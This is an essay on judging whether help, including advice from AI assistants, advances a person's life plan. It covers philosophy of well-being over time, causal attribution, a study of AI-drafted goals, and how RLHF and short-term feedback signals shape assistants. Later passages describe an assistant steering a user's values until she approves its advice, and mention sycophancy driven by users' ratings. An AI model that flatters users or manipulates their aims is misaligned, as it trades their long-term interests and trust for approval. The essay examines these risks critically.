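# Judging Whether Help Advanced a Life Plan: Time Horizons and Counterfactual Attribution

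## What does it mean for help to advance a life plan?

A life plan is a person's set of long-term aims, together with some idea of how to pursue them. Almost nobody has a complete plan, and most people have put only some of their aims in order. Teachers, mentors, careers advisers, friends and now AI assistants help people with such plans, but it is hard to judge whether the help did any good, for two reasons. First, a plan may take years to produce results, so whatever an evaluator can measure soon after the help (a rating, a return visit, a better mood) may have little to do with the eventual result. Second, nobody sees how the same life would have gone without the help, so it is difficult to attribute a late result to any one helper.

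Suppose Ana, a 30-year-old office clerk, wants to become a nurse. She asks an AI assistant whether she should retrain and how, and she acts on only part of the answer. To judge whether the assistant advanced her plan, we first need to know what a plan is and why carrying one out would be good for her.

### Rawls on plans of life

John Rawls gives the best-known account in *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971). He holds that the rational plan for a person determines that person's good. On his view, someone is happy when a rational plan is going more or less well under more or less favourable conditions, and they have good reason to expect that to continue.

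A rational plan must be consistent with certain principles of rational choice, applied to all the relevant features of the person's situation. Among the plans that meet this condition, it must also be the one the person would choose with "full deliberative rationality", meaning with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences.

Three of the principles can be applied almost mechanically. The principle of effective means is to achieve a given aim with as few resources as possible, or to achieve as much as possible with given resources. The principle of inclusiveness is that one plan is better than another if it would achieve everything the other would and at least one thing more. The principle of greater likelihood is that, when two plans have roughly the same aims, the better one gives some of them a higher chance of success and none a lower one. Rawls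 illustrates these principles with a holiday. If a traveller can do in Paris everything she wanted to do in Rome, and something else, she should go to Paris.

He calls these "counting principles", because a person can apply them without asking how much she wants each thing. If two colleges offer Ana the same qualification and one charges less, the principle of effective means selects the cheaper one. But the principles often can't determine a choice, such as whether nursing is worth several years of lower income. They then leave what Rawls calls a maximal class, a set of plans that are each better than any plan outside the set, but none better than the others in it. Ana has to choose among these by her own sense of what she wants and how strongly. Even an adviser who knows far more about nursing than she does has to learn this from her.

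Deliberative rationality is the test for choosing one plan from the set. Rawls adapts it from the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that a person's good is what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and vividly imagined the results of every course open to them. Real people fall short of this, so Rawls distinguishes two standards. Ana's plan is subjectively rational if she does the best a rational person could with the information she has, and she then has no cause to reproach herself if it turns out badly. Her objectively rational plan is the one she would adopt with full and correct information, and this plan determines her real good.

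Rawls thinks a person should stop deliberating once further thought is no longer worth the effort, and he allows that someone might, with great luck, live by impulse and still arrive at the life they would have chosen through deliberation. The test is hypothetical, which makes help hard to judge. An evaluator can ask Ana what her plan is but cannot observe the plan she would have if she knew everything relevant, and an adviser can do a great deal of good or harm where the two plans differ.

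Plans are also ordered, with more general and lasting aims at the top and more specific subplans beneath them. Ana's wish for secure and useful work is near the top. Becoming a nurse is one way of meeting it, and her choice of course and the date she hands in her notice come lower still. Changes at the lower levels do not usually affect the higher ones. If she swaps one course for another, most of the plan stands, but finding that she cannot bear hospitals would affect parts of it much higher up.

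Rawls expects a plan to be vaguer about later years than about the next few, and he warns against picturing it as a "detailed blueprint". Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Under his principle of postponement, a person who may later want one of several things, and does not yet know which, should keep them all open if she can do so without other disadvantage. Her choice of occupation will also shape what she later wants, so in choosing a plan she is partly choosing her future desires. Rawls adds that distance in time is no reason to care less about an aim, although she may give it less weight if it is less likely to come about. A gain to Ana in fifteen years therefore counts as much as the same gain next month, and an evaluator who looks only at next month leaves out most of what she asked about.

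### Pleasure, desire and reported satisfaction

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whatever that person's attitude to them. Hedonist and desire theories are closer to Rawls's view and easier to confuse with it.

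For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Ana's training could be tiring and bring little pleasure for years while her plan goes exactly as it should, and comfortable years at the office might not advance it. Rawls argues that once pleasure is defined precisely enough to calculate with, as a feeling of some intensity and duration, it is no longer believable as the only thing worth aiming at. Agreeable feelings also differ in kind, and people must still decide how to weigh a short intense one against a long mild one, so the problem of competing aims returns. Hedonists reply that it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person except to the extent that they enjoy it. A hedonist could accept that Ana's plan matters, but only for the enjoyment it leads to.

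Desire theories come closer to the idea of advancing a life plan. In the usual version, a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired comes about, whether or not the person feels anything. *Plans, Open Future and the Prospects for a Good Life* (Steinfath, 2023) classes Rawls as a desire theorist for whom the good is the satisfaction of rational desire. The restriction to rational desire matters because a person's desires can conflict. Ana may want to quit her office job tomorrow, keep her salary and become a nurse. If an adviser's encouragement leads her to quit tomorrow and she then cannot afford the nursing course, she has satisfied one desire but damaged her plan. Making a plan means ranking desires, fitting them together over time and dropping those that depend on false beliefs.

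Surveys usually record life satisfaction, which is people's own judgement of how their life is going. Social scientists like the measure, but a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies well-being, notes that philosophers have barely discussed it as a theory. The paper argues that it is a kind of desire theory, concerned with what people want for their lives overall. If so, a life-satisfaction score should be a better guide to Ana's plan than a mood score is. But the score can mislead when she is wrong about the facts. If she were delighted with a course that, unknown to her, does not lead to a nursing licence, she would report high satisfaction while making no progress on her plan.

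Rawls considers a definition of happiness under which someone like Ana would count as happy as long as she never discovered her mistake, a condition he calls a "fool's paradise". He prefers a definition that requires her confidence to rest on sound beliefs, though he admits that his case for it is not strictly an argument. It won't persuade someone who thinks that only a person's own judgment of her life matters. But Ana asked how to become a nurse, and her contentment with the wrong course is irrelevant to that question.

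### The objection from surprise

In his essay "The Idea of a Life Plan" (1999), the philosopher Charles Larmore calls the notion that life should be the object of a plan "false to the human condition". He thinks happiness in life comes less often from goods people had reason to pursue than from goods that happen to them. Mintoff (2009), who defends life plans against him, identifies two objections in this view. The first is that a person's idea of the good draws on past experience, so it will inevitably leave out goods they have yet to discover. The second is that being surprised by an unforeseen good is itself one of the things that make life worth living, and nobody can plan for that. Ana might discover on a hospital placement that she loves teaching, or she might meet the person she marries there, though she asked the assistant about neither.

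The usual reply draws on Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, who has a less rigid idea of what plans are. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman says people make plans because they have limited time and attention for deliberating when the moment to act arrives, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later activities. A partial plan is enough for both purposes. In his example, he has decided to fly home on Sunday evening but still has to work out how to reach the airport. He can't take an afternoon limousine because he has arranged to see an old friend then, which leaves a taxi or a bus. His plans determine what he still has to decide and limit his options, but he can settle the details later.

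Such intentions are stable but "not irrevocable". Reconsidering one takes time and can unsettle other plans built around it. So it can be reasonable for someone to keep an intention they would have dropped had they reconsidered, if the improvement would have been too small to justify the time and disruption. When the improvement would be large enough, they do better to reconsider.

Bratman wrote about plans in general and, as Steinfath points out, did not extend his theory to life plans, but Mintoff does. For Mintoff, a life plan is a decision "in outline and subject to revision" about one's highest aims and their priority, and someone who has one can still be surprised by a new good and change direction. He also thinks Larmore overrates surprise, because the delight of discovering something is worth less than the thing discovered, and it would usually have been better to know about it sooner.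 Mintoff concedes that people can live well without a plan, and he recommends one only to those who have the capacity to choose, real options and a fairly stable society.

Steinfath argues that planners who leave room for adjustment are still trying to constrain the future, and that they picture themselves staying much the same while they carry out the plan. But living changes people in ways they cannot predict. After three years on the wards, Ana may be less a clerk who has achieved her aim than a different person with different aims.

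I think Bratman and Mintoff successfully defend a narrower view than the one Rawls wanted. On their account, revising a plan does not in itself count as failing at it, so the plan can still serve as a yardstick. But part of Larmore's point stands, since some of what turns out best in Ana's life may never have figured in any version of her plan. Help can therefore advance a plan without improving the life overall, or improve the life without advancing the plan. An evaluator who measures only whether help advanced the plan has not measured whether it made the life better.

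### Four things help can do

When someone asks for advice, Rawls observes, they want an opinion about what is best for them, and a good adviser takes up their standpoint. His example is a climber advising another climber on the equipment and route for a difficult pitch. From Ana's standpoint, the assistant's answer might have any of four results:

- Success becomes likelier. She learns of an entry requirement that she would otherwise have missed, and she gets a place.
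- Success comes sooner or costs less. She would have qualified anyway, by a longer or more expensive route.
- The plan itself gets better. She finds out what shift work is like and settles on another job in health care, or she finds a way to include an aim she had thought she must give up.
- She feels helped, and nothing else changes.

The first three correspond roughly to Rawls's principles of greater likelihood, effective means and inclusiveness, and deliberative rationality covers the rest of the third. Rawls meant these principles for a person choosing a plan, but they also work fairly well for judging a helper.

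These results can conflict. A cheaper route may be riskier. Advice that improves the plan may lead Ana to give up on nursing, and an evaluator who checks only whether she became a nurse would record that advice as a failure. Feeling helped raises a different problem, because on the evening of the conversation Ana might rate encouragement just as highly whether or not it goes on to advance her plan. If it keeps her studying through a bad winter, it makes success likelier and belongs with the first result, but if it changes nothing she does, it leaves the plan where it was.

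### Which plan, by when, compared with what

"The assistant advanced Ana's plan" sounds like a complete claim. It cannot be true or false until someone specifies three things.

Whether help advanced a plan depends partly on which version of the plan we use. When Ana typed her question, she planned to become a nurse. By the end of the conversation, her plan may have been to try a part-time course first, and the plan she would choose with full information may be different from both. If she gives up nursing after learning about night shifts, the help set back her original plan but may have served her fully informed plan very well. It is hard to decide which version should govern the judgment.

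An evaluator must also choose a date at which to judge the help. One year into training, Ana has less money, less free time and no qualification, so the help looks like a loss. Once she is registered and working, it looks like a success, and it may look doubtful again if she leaves the profession exhausted some years later. These judgments are compatible because they use different horizons, where a horizon is the length of time after the help over which an evaluator counts its results.

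Finally, the claim needs a baseline, the alternative the evaluator compares with Ana's actual life. She might have had no advice, an hour with a careers adviser, or a better answer from the same assistant. The help may have advanced her plan compared with no advice but held it back compared with the careers adviser, so the evaluator needs to justify the choice of baseline. Two people could agree about every event in Ana's life and still disagree about whether the assistant helped her, because they had specified the claim differently.

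### The causal vocabulary

Statisticians describe this kind of comparison in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y be how far Ana has got with a stated version of her plan by a stated date. Y(1) is the value Y would take with the help, and Y(0) is what it would be under the chosen baseline. The individual effect of the help on Ana is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both values, because only one of the two outcomes happens. The other is called the counterfactual.

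The average effect is the mean of the individual effects in a group of people, and here the prospects are better, because of a piece of arithmetic:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Researchers can estimate the two averages on the right from two groups of people, one that got the help and one that did not. But the comparison may suffer from confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in a way that affects their results and is not due to the help. Clerks who ask an assistant about retraining may be more determined or have more savings than clerks who never ask, and they might have done better anyway.

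Randomisation deals with this by using a lottery to decide who gets the help. If enough people take part, those who get the help and those who don't will be about equal on average in determination, savings and everything else that was already in place, including things nobody measured. The difference between the two groups' average results is then an estimate of the help's average effect. Help that benefits a thousand clerks on average may still harm some of them, and Ana could be among those harmed.

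## When should the judgment be made, and by which version of the plan?

Suppose Ana does retrain. Each of her three training years is 10 units worse for her than the same year at the office would have been, and each year after that is 5 units better. The unit is an arbitrary amount of well-being, and nobody could measure it this exactly. But the arithmetic shows when the verdict on the assistant's advice changes. Once the training is over, the running total after T years is

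5 × (T − 3) − 30

This gives a total of −30 at year 3, 0 at year 9 and +30 at year 15. An evaluator who stops at year 3 measures the plan at its lowest point. If Ana gives up nursing at the end of year 7 and goes back to a job like her old one, the total stays at −10.

The date of the judgment can also reverse the ranking of two pieces of advice. Suppose the assistant could have recommended an evening bookkeeping course, with which Ana would lose 2 units in the first year and gain 1 unit each year afterwards.

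| Running total at the end of | Nursing | Bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −10 | −2 |
| Year 3 | −30 | 0 |
| Year 9 | 0 | +6 |
| Year 15 | +30 | +12 |

Bookkeeping stays ahead until halfway through the eleventh year. An evaluator who always judges early will therefore favour advisers who recommend small, quick improvements, even to people who would gain more from a slower plan. Waiting until the end of Ana's life would avoid that mistake, but the verdict would come too late to improve anyone's advice. Some philosophers also reject the table's assumption that we can value a stretch of someone's life by adding up its years.

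### Is a life worth the sum of its years?

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that a life's value for the person living it is the sum of their well-being at each moment. He imagines two lives. One starts in deprivation and rises through setbacks to success and a peaceful retirement. The other starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides into misery. Every moment in one life is matched by an equally good moment in the other, so the totals are the same. Velleman thinks most people would still call the improving life better.

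Velleman thinks these people prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse because they care about the trend. He doubts that they are assuming the joys of maturity are greater than those of childhood, as someone who judges a life by adding up its well-being might suspect. He also points out that if adding were correct, every unhappy year of childhood would permanently lower the best total a person could reach, and nobody reads the opening chapters of a biography that way.

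The trend is only part of Velleman's explanation. A politician who has struggled for years might win office, or might win the lottery and retire. Both events could improve his well-being by the same amount, but only the election makes the struggle worthwhile. Velleman concludes that later events change the meaning of earlier ones, and that an event's meaning determines what it contributes to the life's value. Since meaning depends on how events are connected, the value of a life can't be calculated from yearly well-being scores, even if later years are given more weight.

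Ana's total could reach +30 in two ways. She might qualify and enjoy her work, or she might fail her final exams, go back to the office and receive an inheritance that makes each later year 5 units better. On Velleman's view the first life is better, because the hard years led to the good ones. So even a perfect measurement at year 3 could not settle what the training years contributed to Ana's life, because that depends partly on what happens later.

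People live from moment to moment as well as through a whole life, and Velleman thinks they have separate interests in each. An exhausting winter in Ana's second year is still bad for her at the time, whatever comes of it. A low score that winter and a favourable judgment at year 15 can both be right.

The main objection is that a life story matters only if the person feels the difference. Richard Kraut takes this position in an essay also called *Well-Being and Time*, which defends adding up the good and subtracting the bad. On his view, the two versions of Ana's life differ in value only if she feels differently about them, for example if she is proud of her training in one and bitter about it in the other, and an accurate yearly score would already include those feelings. *A new well-being atomism* also holds that a life's value depends only on the value of its moments, but its account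 of a moment's value is meant to be rich enough to capture what interests Velleman.

Velleman's argument relies on readers sharing his reactions to examples, which he presents as reasonable judgments without insisting that each is true. Someone who reacts differently has little reason to stop measuring a life by adding up well-being from moment to moment. The practical difference for an evaluator is fairly small, since both Kraut and Velleman would have reason to ask Ana at year 15 what came of her training, Kraut to learn how she feels about it and Velleman to learn whether it led anywhere.

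### Achieved goals and past sacrifices

Some philosophers think that achieving a goal is good for a person in itself, apart from the value of what they gain and the pleasure of working for it. Keller (2004) contrasts this with an instrumental view, which holds that achieving a goal benefits people only if they had an independent reason to want the result. A hedonist, for instance, would say that someone benefits from achieving a happy life but not from achieving the goal of eating a bowlful of gravel.

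Keller himself holds that achieving a goal is good in itself for the person who achieves it, even if the goal wasn't worth having. According to Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, he also holds that success adds more to a person's life when more productive effort has gone into it. On this view, help can have an awkward consequence: if the assistant finds Ana an easier route to the same qualification, qualifying adds less to her life because it took less effort.

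Portmore thinks Keller's principle about effort is wrong. He imagines choosing between reading the complete works of Hemingway and those of Tolstoy, which he supposes are equally long and equally rewarding. Hemingway's fill more volumes, so reading them would take more trips to the library. The principle implies that the extra trips are a reason to choose Hemingway, which is hard to believe.

Portmore appeals to sacrifice instead of effort. Two athletes train equally hard for the Olympics, but one loves training and is happy to be away from home, while the other dislikes it and misses his family. The second seems to have more to lose from failure. Portmore concludes that people benefit when their sacrifices turn out not to have been for nothing, which he calls redeeming the sacrifices. Redemption can at most cancel the harm of a sacrifice, so his view gives nobody a reason to seek out hardship.

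Portmore's definition of sacrifice covers only choices that people know to be worse for themselves and make anyway for the sake of some end. Ana's training doesn't count if she expects it to make her better off, but it would count if she knew she would be happier at the office and retrained because she wanted to look after the sick. Many ordinary plans for self-improvement therefore fall outside his theory, though Velleman's remarks about wasted effort still apply to them.

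The usual objection to redemption is that it encourages people to continue with a failing plan because of what they have already lost. Suppose Ana made this kind of sacrifice, and after two years and 20 lost units she wants to leave. Most economists would tell her to ignore the 20 units, because nothing she does now can recover them. Portmore replies that finishing the course may change how much those years detract from her life as a whole, even if it cannot change how bad they were.

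An assistant that accepted this reply could use it to urge almost anyone to carry on. But Portmore caps the value of redeeming the two years at the 20 units she gave up for them, so she should still leave if finishing would make her more than 20 units worse off in other ways.

### When does a fulfilled wish benefit someone?

Desire theorists, who think that what is good for people is getting what they want, face a puzzle about when people benefit. For example, if Ana wants at 30 to be a nurse and becomes one at 33, when does she benefit?

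Dorsey (2013), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, answers that Ana benefits at the times when she has the desire. Qualifying at 33 therefore makes her life at 30 better than it would otherwise have been. He draws this surprising conclusion from two ideas that attract people to desire theories. The first is that nothing can be good for a person who does not care about it. Dorsey applies this to each moment, so Ana cannot benefit from being a nurse at a time when she does not want to be one. The second is that a fulfilled desire can benefit people who never learn it was fulfilled, as when a parent's efforts help a child succeed far away. If the benefit does not depend on experience, Dorsey sees no reason why the desire and its object must occur at the same time.

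If he is right, nobody can know at the end of year 1 how well that year went for Ana, because the answer depends partly on whether she later qualifies, which a mood score taken that year would not measure.

Many philosophers find it incredible that a later event could benefit someone at an earlier time. Dorsey discusses Ben Bradley's example of a pianist called Kate, who gives up most of September to practise and then plays brilliantly in a concert at the end of the month. It is natural to say that her work pays off at the concert, but it seems much stranger to say that the concert made early September go better for her. Velleman similarly holds that nobody thinks a deprived youth was less bad at the time because the person's hopes later came true.

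Dorsey replies that Kate did give up real goods in September, such as evenings with friends, so his theory allows for sacrifice. He adds that critics who appeal to how dull the practice felt assume that only experience matters, which desire theorists deny.

Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, objects instead that people cannot receive a benefit before all the conditions for it hold, just as a lecturer whose tenure application will succeed next month does not have tenure yet. He describes Gary, who at 21 longs to live in Japan, loses all interest by his late twenties, and is sent there by his employer at 30. On Dorsey's view, the move benefited Gary at 21, when he was still waiting. If a benefit comes when the desired thing happens, the move benefits him at 30, when he no longer cares. Choo finds both answers implausible and concludes that the fulfillment of Gary's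 old wish never benefits him.

Choo admits that not everyone shares his intuitions. Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying desires people no longer hold does improve their past well-being.

This dispute matters little when a plan is stable. If Ana still wants to be a nurse when she becomes one, Dorsey and Choo agree that she benefits, and an evaluator looking back from year 15 usually doesn't need to decide in which year she benefited. But if she has lost interest by the time she becomes a nurse, they disagree about whether fulfilling the old wish benefited her at all.

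### Plans cut short

Suppose a careless driver kills Ana at the end of year 3, a week before she would have registered as a nurse. Her running total is −30, and she has passed every exam. Did the assistant advance her plan?

Portmore describes a similar case. Dr. Smith neglects her family for most of her adult life to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She finds one, but has a heart attack on her way to publish it. A stranger who objects to her use of fetal stem cells destroys her records, and she dies a few days later. Portmore judges that her sacrifices were for nothing, despite her great discovery, because she wanted to cure people but cured nobody. Keller's theory would not credit Ana with becoming a nurse either, although she did achieve smaller goals such as passing her exams. On Dorsey's theory, her wish to become a nurse never benefits her, because it never came true.

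These answers concern completion, meaning whether the aim came about. Progress is how much of what the plan needed was in place, and Ana had almost all of it. The assistant may well have contributed to her progress, while the driver prevented completion. An evaluator who counts only completed plans would rate advice that took Ana to the last week the same as advice that never got her to apply. But an evaluator who counts only progress would reward an adviser for steering people into long courses that few finish.

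The value of partial progress depends on what else the person can do with it, so no general rate converts progress into a share of success. Completing two-thirds of a nursing course does not qualify anyone to work as a nurse. But if Ana survives the accident with an injury that rules out ward work, her credits may count towards a qualification in health administration.

In a similar example from Portmore, Dave takes a second job to pay for his daughter's education, but she dies shortly before college, and he spends the savings on a more comfortable retirement for himself and his wife. Portmore argues that Dave's sacrifice was not wasted, because he would have been willing to make it for the retirement too. Whether Ana's credits likewise keep her training from being wasted depends on whether she would have thought a career in administration worth the trouble.

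An evaluator also needs to know what the plan was meant to achieve. Portmore imagines prisoners of war who risk their lives to build a bridge, which their own side then destroys. If they built it to feel like human beings rather than caged animals, they achieved their aim. Likewise, if Ana enrolled partly to find out whether she could cope with studying, she completed that part of her plan in the first year.

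Velleman's distinction between how well a life goes at each moment and how well it goes as a whole helps here. He thinks it is wrong to say that people who die in the middle of their work fared worse and worse towards the end because they kept forming ambitions that would fail. Ana's last year went as well for her as it seemed to at the time, even if her death spoiled the story of her life.

Some plans can also succeed after the planner's death. Dorsey quotes Derek Parfit on parents who want to have brought up their children successfully. Some philosophers accept that failure is bad for such a parent even if the parent is living in exile and never hears of it. Parfit argues that they must then say the same of a parent who has died, since death only ensures that the parent will never know. If Ana was training partly so that her younger sister would follow her into nursing, that aim could still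 be met after Ana's death.

### When the plan itself changes

People also abandon plans they could have finished. Suppose that over several months of conversations with the assistant, Ana loses interest in nursing and decides to open a café. At 30 she would have thought this a bad trade, but at 40 she is delighted with it. An evaluator could side with the earlier Ana or the later one, or try to take her whole life into account.

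Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known case for siding with the earlier self. A young socialist nobleman in Russia will inherit a large estate and plans to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. A helper who keeps such a promise serves the young man against the wishes of the older one. But few people would want an assistant to hold them this firmly to everything they said at 30.

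Parfit also asks how much past desires should count. Many desires are conditional on lasting. Someone who wants to swim this afternoon usually wants to only if they still feel like it then. As an example of an unconditional desire, Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not the wish lasted, and that years later it has gone. It is hard to believe that he now has a reason to write poems for the sake of his younger self. But, as Parfit points out, someone who thinks that all the times in a life matter equally will find it hard to explain why past desires should count for nothing.

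The later self knows how things turned out, but L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why this may not be enough to settle the judgment. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about most. Her examples include becoming a parent and an imagined case of becoming a vampire, in which friends who have already become vampires say that they love it and that no human could understand. People deciding whether to have such an experience cannot work out how good the new life would be by their current standards, because they don't know what it is like, and they will have different standards once they are living it.

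Paul suggests that such a choice can still be rational if people make it to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Critics reply that reports from others who have made the same choice are useful evidence. Paul answers that people who relied on those reports alone would leave their own point of view out of a decision about their own lives. Ana can know at 40 what running a café is like, which she could not know at 30, but she judges it with preferences that running a café helped to form.

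Richard Pettigrew proposes a way of taking all of a person's selves into account in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats them rather like members of a group who have to decide something together, and values an option by a weighted average of the values that the selves would give it. With just two selves,

value of an option = w × earlier self's rating + (1 − w) × later self's rating

where w is the weight on the earlier self, between 0 and 1. Suppose that Ana at 30 rates life as a nurse at 8 out of 10 and life as a café owner at 3. Suppose also that she would grow into either life, so that at 40 she would give a 9 to whichever one she was living. Nursing then scores 9 − w and the café scores 9 − 6w. If only the later self counts, w is 0 and the two options tie, because Ana would have approved of either. Any weight on the earlier self puts nursing ahead.

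The result changes if nursing would have worn her out. If she would rate nursing only 5 by age 40, the café scores higher unless her earlier self's rating gets more than four-ninths of the weight.

Pettigrew thinks past selves have some claim on the present self, partly because the present self may have benefited from their sacrifices, but he leaves people considerable freedom in setting the weights. This limits the method's use to an evaluator, since two evaluators with different weights may reach opposite verdicts. It is also unclear whether a 9 from Ana at 40 means the same as a 9 from her at 30.

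Velleman would look at how the two plans are connected. He suggests that a life spent pursuing and fulfilling ambitions may be better than one spent repeatedly dropping old ambitions for new ones, even if the two are equally good from day to day. This counts against an assistant that is always ready to suggest a new project. But an abandoned plan can still contribute to a later one. Portmore adapts an example of Velleman's about two men who each have ten miserable years in a first marriage and ten happy years in a second. Only one learned anything from his first marriage, and his second succeeds because of it. Portmore thinks he has the better life. If Ana had spent a year on the wards before changing her mind, and had learned to stay calm with difficult strangers, that year would have helped her run the café.

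### Approval that the help itself produces

Ana at 40 thinks the assistant's advice was excellent, but the assistant may have led her to that opinion. Over those months it dwelt on the pleasures of independence, and she came to value being her own boss. She now judges the advice by that value. If the assistant had praised nursing instead, she might have been just as grateful at 40, for reasons she had come to care about through nursing. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the café was the better advice, much as the vampires' enthusiasm is weak evidence that a human should join them.

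Waiting longer does not solve this problem and can make it worse. Moving the evaluation from year 3 to year 15 gives slow plans time to produce results, but it also gives Ana twelve more years to get used to her new aims and forget how strongly she held the old ones.

Disregarding all such approval would be too strict. Good teachers change what their pupils care about, and a pupil who comes to love mathematics is not wrong to be grateful. It matters how the aims changed. If Ana dropped nursing because she learned that she would have to work nights, when her mother needs her at home, she would have accepted that reason at 30. She would not have accepted dropping it because the assistant sounded keener on cafés. Paul's examples fall between these cases, because no description could have given Ana the relevant knowledge in advance.

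As a precaution, an evaluator can record Ana's plan in her own words before she gets any help. Years later, the evaluator can ask how far she got with that plan and, separately, how she feels about the one she has now. If she has made progress on the original plan and is glad of it, the help has not simply taught her to like a substitute. If she is content but has abandoned the original plan, the evaluator needs to find out why. The record doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later Ana is right, but without it the evaluator may never notice that the plan changed.

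### Goals written by an AI system

An assistant can also influence a plan by putting it into words for someone. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Optimized but Unowned*. They registered their main predictions in advance and, early in the year, recruited 470 American adults who had not already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group wrote three personal goals based on their reflections. The other retyped, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflections, so that both groups did some typing.

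The AI-written goals were better by the usual checklist, which asks whether a goal is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. Another AI model scored them at 4.69 out of 5 on average, against 3.70 for the goals people wrote themselves, and human raters who checked a sample of 90 found a similar gap. But people felt much less attached to them:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Wrote their own goals | Received AI-written goals |
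|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the goals are one's own | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving them | 5.70 | 4.98 |

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected the clearer goals to make people at least as confident.

Two weeks later, 332 people answered a follow-up survey, with similar response rates in the two groups. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those whose goals the AI had written. On average, people had acted on 1.95 of their three goals if they wrote them and 1.43 if the AI did.

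Chi and colleagues attribute much of this to ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own. They estimated that ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action, though the margin of error nearly included zero. The loss of commitment they traced to weaker ownership was about 55% larger among people with little general confidence in their abilities than among people with a lot. The less confident people may be the most inclined to ask for help.

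Random assignment makes it credible that how people got their goals caused the difference in what they reported. It is less certain that feelings of ownership explain the difference, because the researchers did not assign those feelings at random. People who wrote their own goals may have chosen things they already meant to do and would have done anyway. The AI model had little information about each person beyond a short reflection, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how well its goals suited them. A model with more information, or one that only suggested changes to a person's own draft, might have done less damage.

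The follow-up also relied on people's own reports and covered only two weeks, which is very early in a plan like Ana's. In that time the gap in ownership narrowed from about 2.0 points to 1.6, and the gap in commitment from 1.5 to 1.3. Nobody yet knows whether people who keep an AI-written goal for a year come to see it as their own.

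## What do AI assistants measure, and over how long?

Chi and colleagues waited two weeks before asking people what they had done about their goals. Companies that run AI assistants usually hear from people much sooner. They rely on early signals, meaning anything they can measure soon after the help. If Ana asks an assistant whether she should retrain as a nurse, the company that runs it can collect about five kinds of signal, over roughly these time spans:

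| Signal | What the company learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether Ana liked the answer | Seconds or minutes later |
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two answers she prefers | Before she has acted on either |
| Task completion | Whether she did what she came to do | Usually by the end of the session |
| Return visits | Whether she uses the assistant again | A day to a month later |
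| Retention | Whether she is still a user | Months later, sometimes longer |

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In a case like Ana's, "what they came for" could mean the answer she got within a minute or her goal of becoming a nurse, which will take years. None of the five signals records whether she becomes a nurse.

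### How ratings change a model

Ana's thumbs-up does not alter the assistant she is talking to, but it may help to shape a later version. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers. A common form of it works like this:

1. A company trains a language model on a very large amount of text, and then on examples of good answers.
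2. People look at pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
3. The company trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, known as the reward.
4. The assistant writes answers to many new questions, and the preference model scores them. The training process then adjusts the assistant so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

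In step 3, researchers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards, r(A) and r(B):

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 50% if their rewards are equal, and about 73% if A's reward is one point higher. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. The preference model can then score millions of answers that no person has read, so whatever the raters tended to like, even for bad reasons, influences all of those scores.

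Companies combine this reward with others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the company's criteria, and explains that the weight on each shapes how the model behaves. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also be a separate reward. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests with a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage of the new version.

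### The gap between h and H

Let h be the latest time at which the company records a signal it uses for tuning, and let H be the time by which the person wants results. For Ana, h might be ten minutes or a month, and H might be fifteen years. For any answer a, let S(a) be the average signal by time h among people who ask a question like hers, and let Y(a) be their average result by time H. The company tunes the assistant towards answers with a high S, but Ana wants the answer with the highest Y.

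S is a proxy, a measure used in place of the thing one cares about. It does not have to equal Y. It only has to put the answers in the same order, so that

S(a) > S(b) whenever Y(a) > Y(b)

This can fail because the benefit comes after h. Suppose two answers are equally clear and friendly, but only one warns Ana to check that her course leads to a nursing licence. If she does not yet realise how much this matters, she will rate the two answers the same. The warning could save her three years, but it adds nothing to the reward. If one answer were slightly warmer, training would favour that one, whether or not it contained the warning.

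The ranking can also be reversed, because a plan's drawbacks often come before its benefits. In the earlier comparison of Ana's options, bookkeeping was ahead of nursing for the first ten years. A company that tuned its assistant on reports of well-being after one year would therefore teach it to recommend bookkeeping, even if every report were honest. Collecting more of these reports would only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

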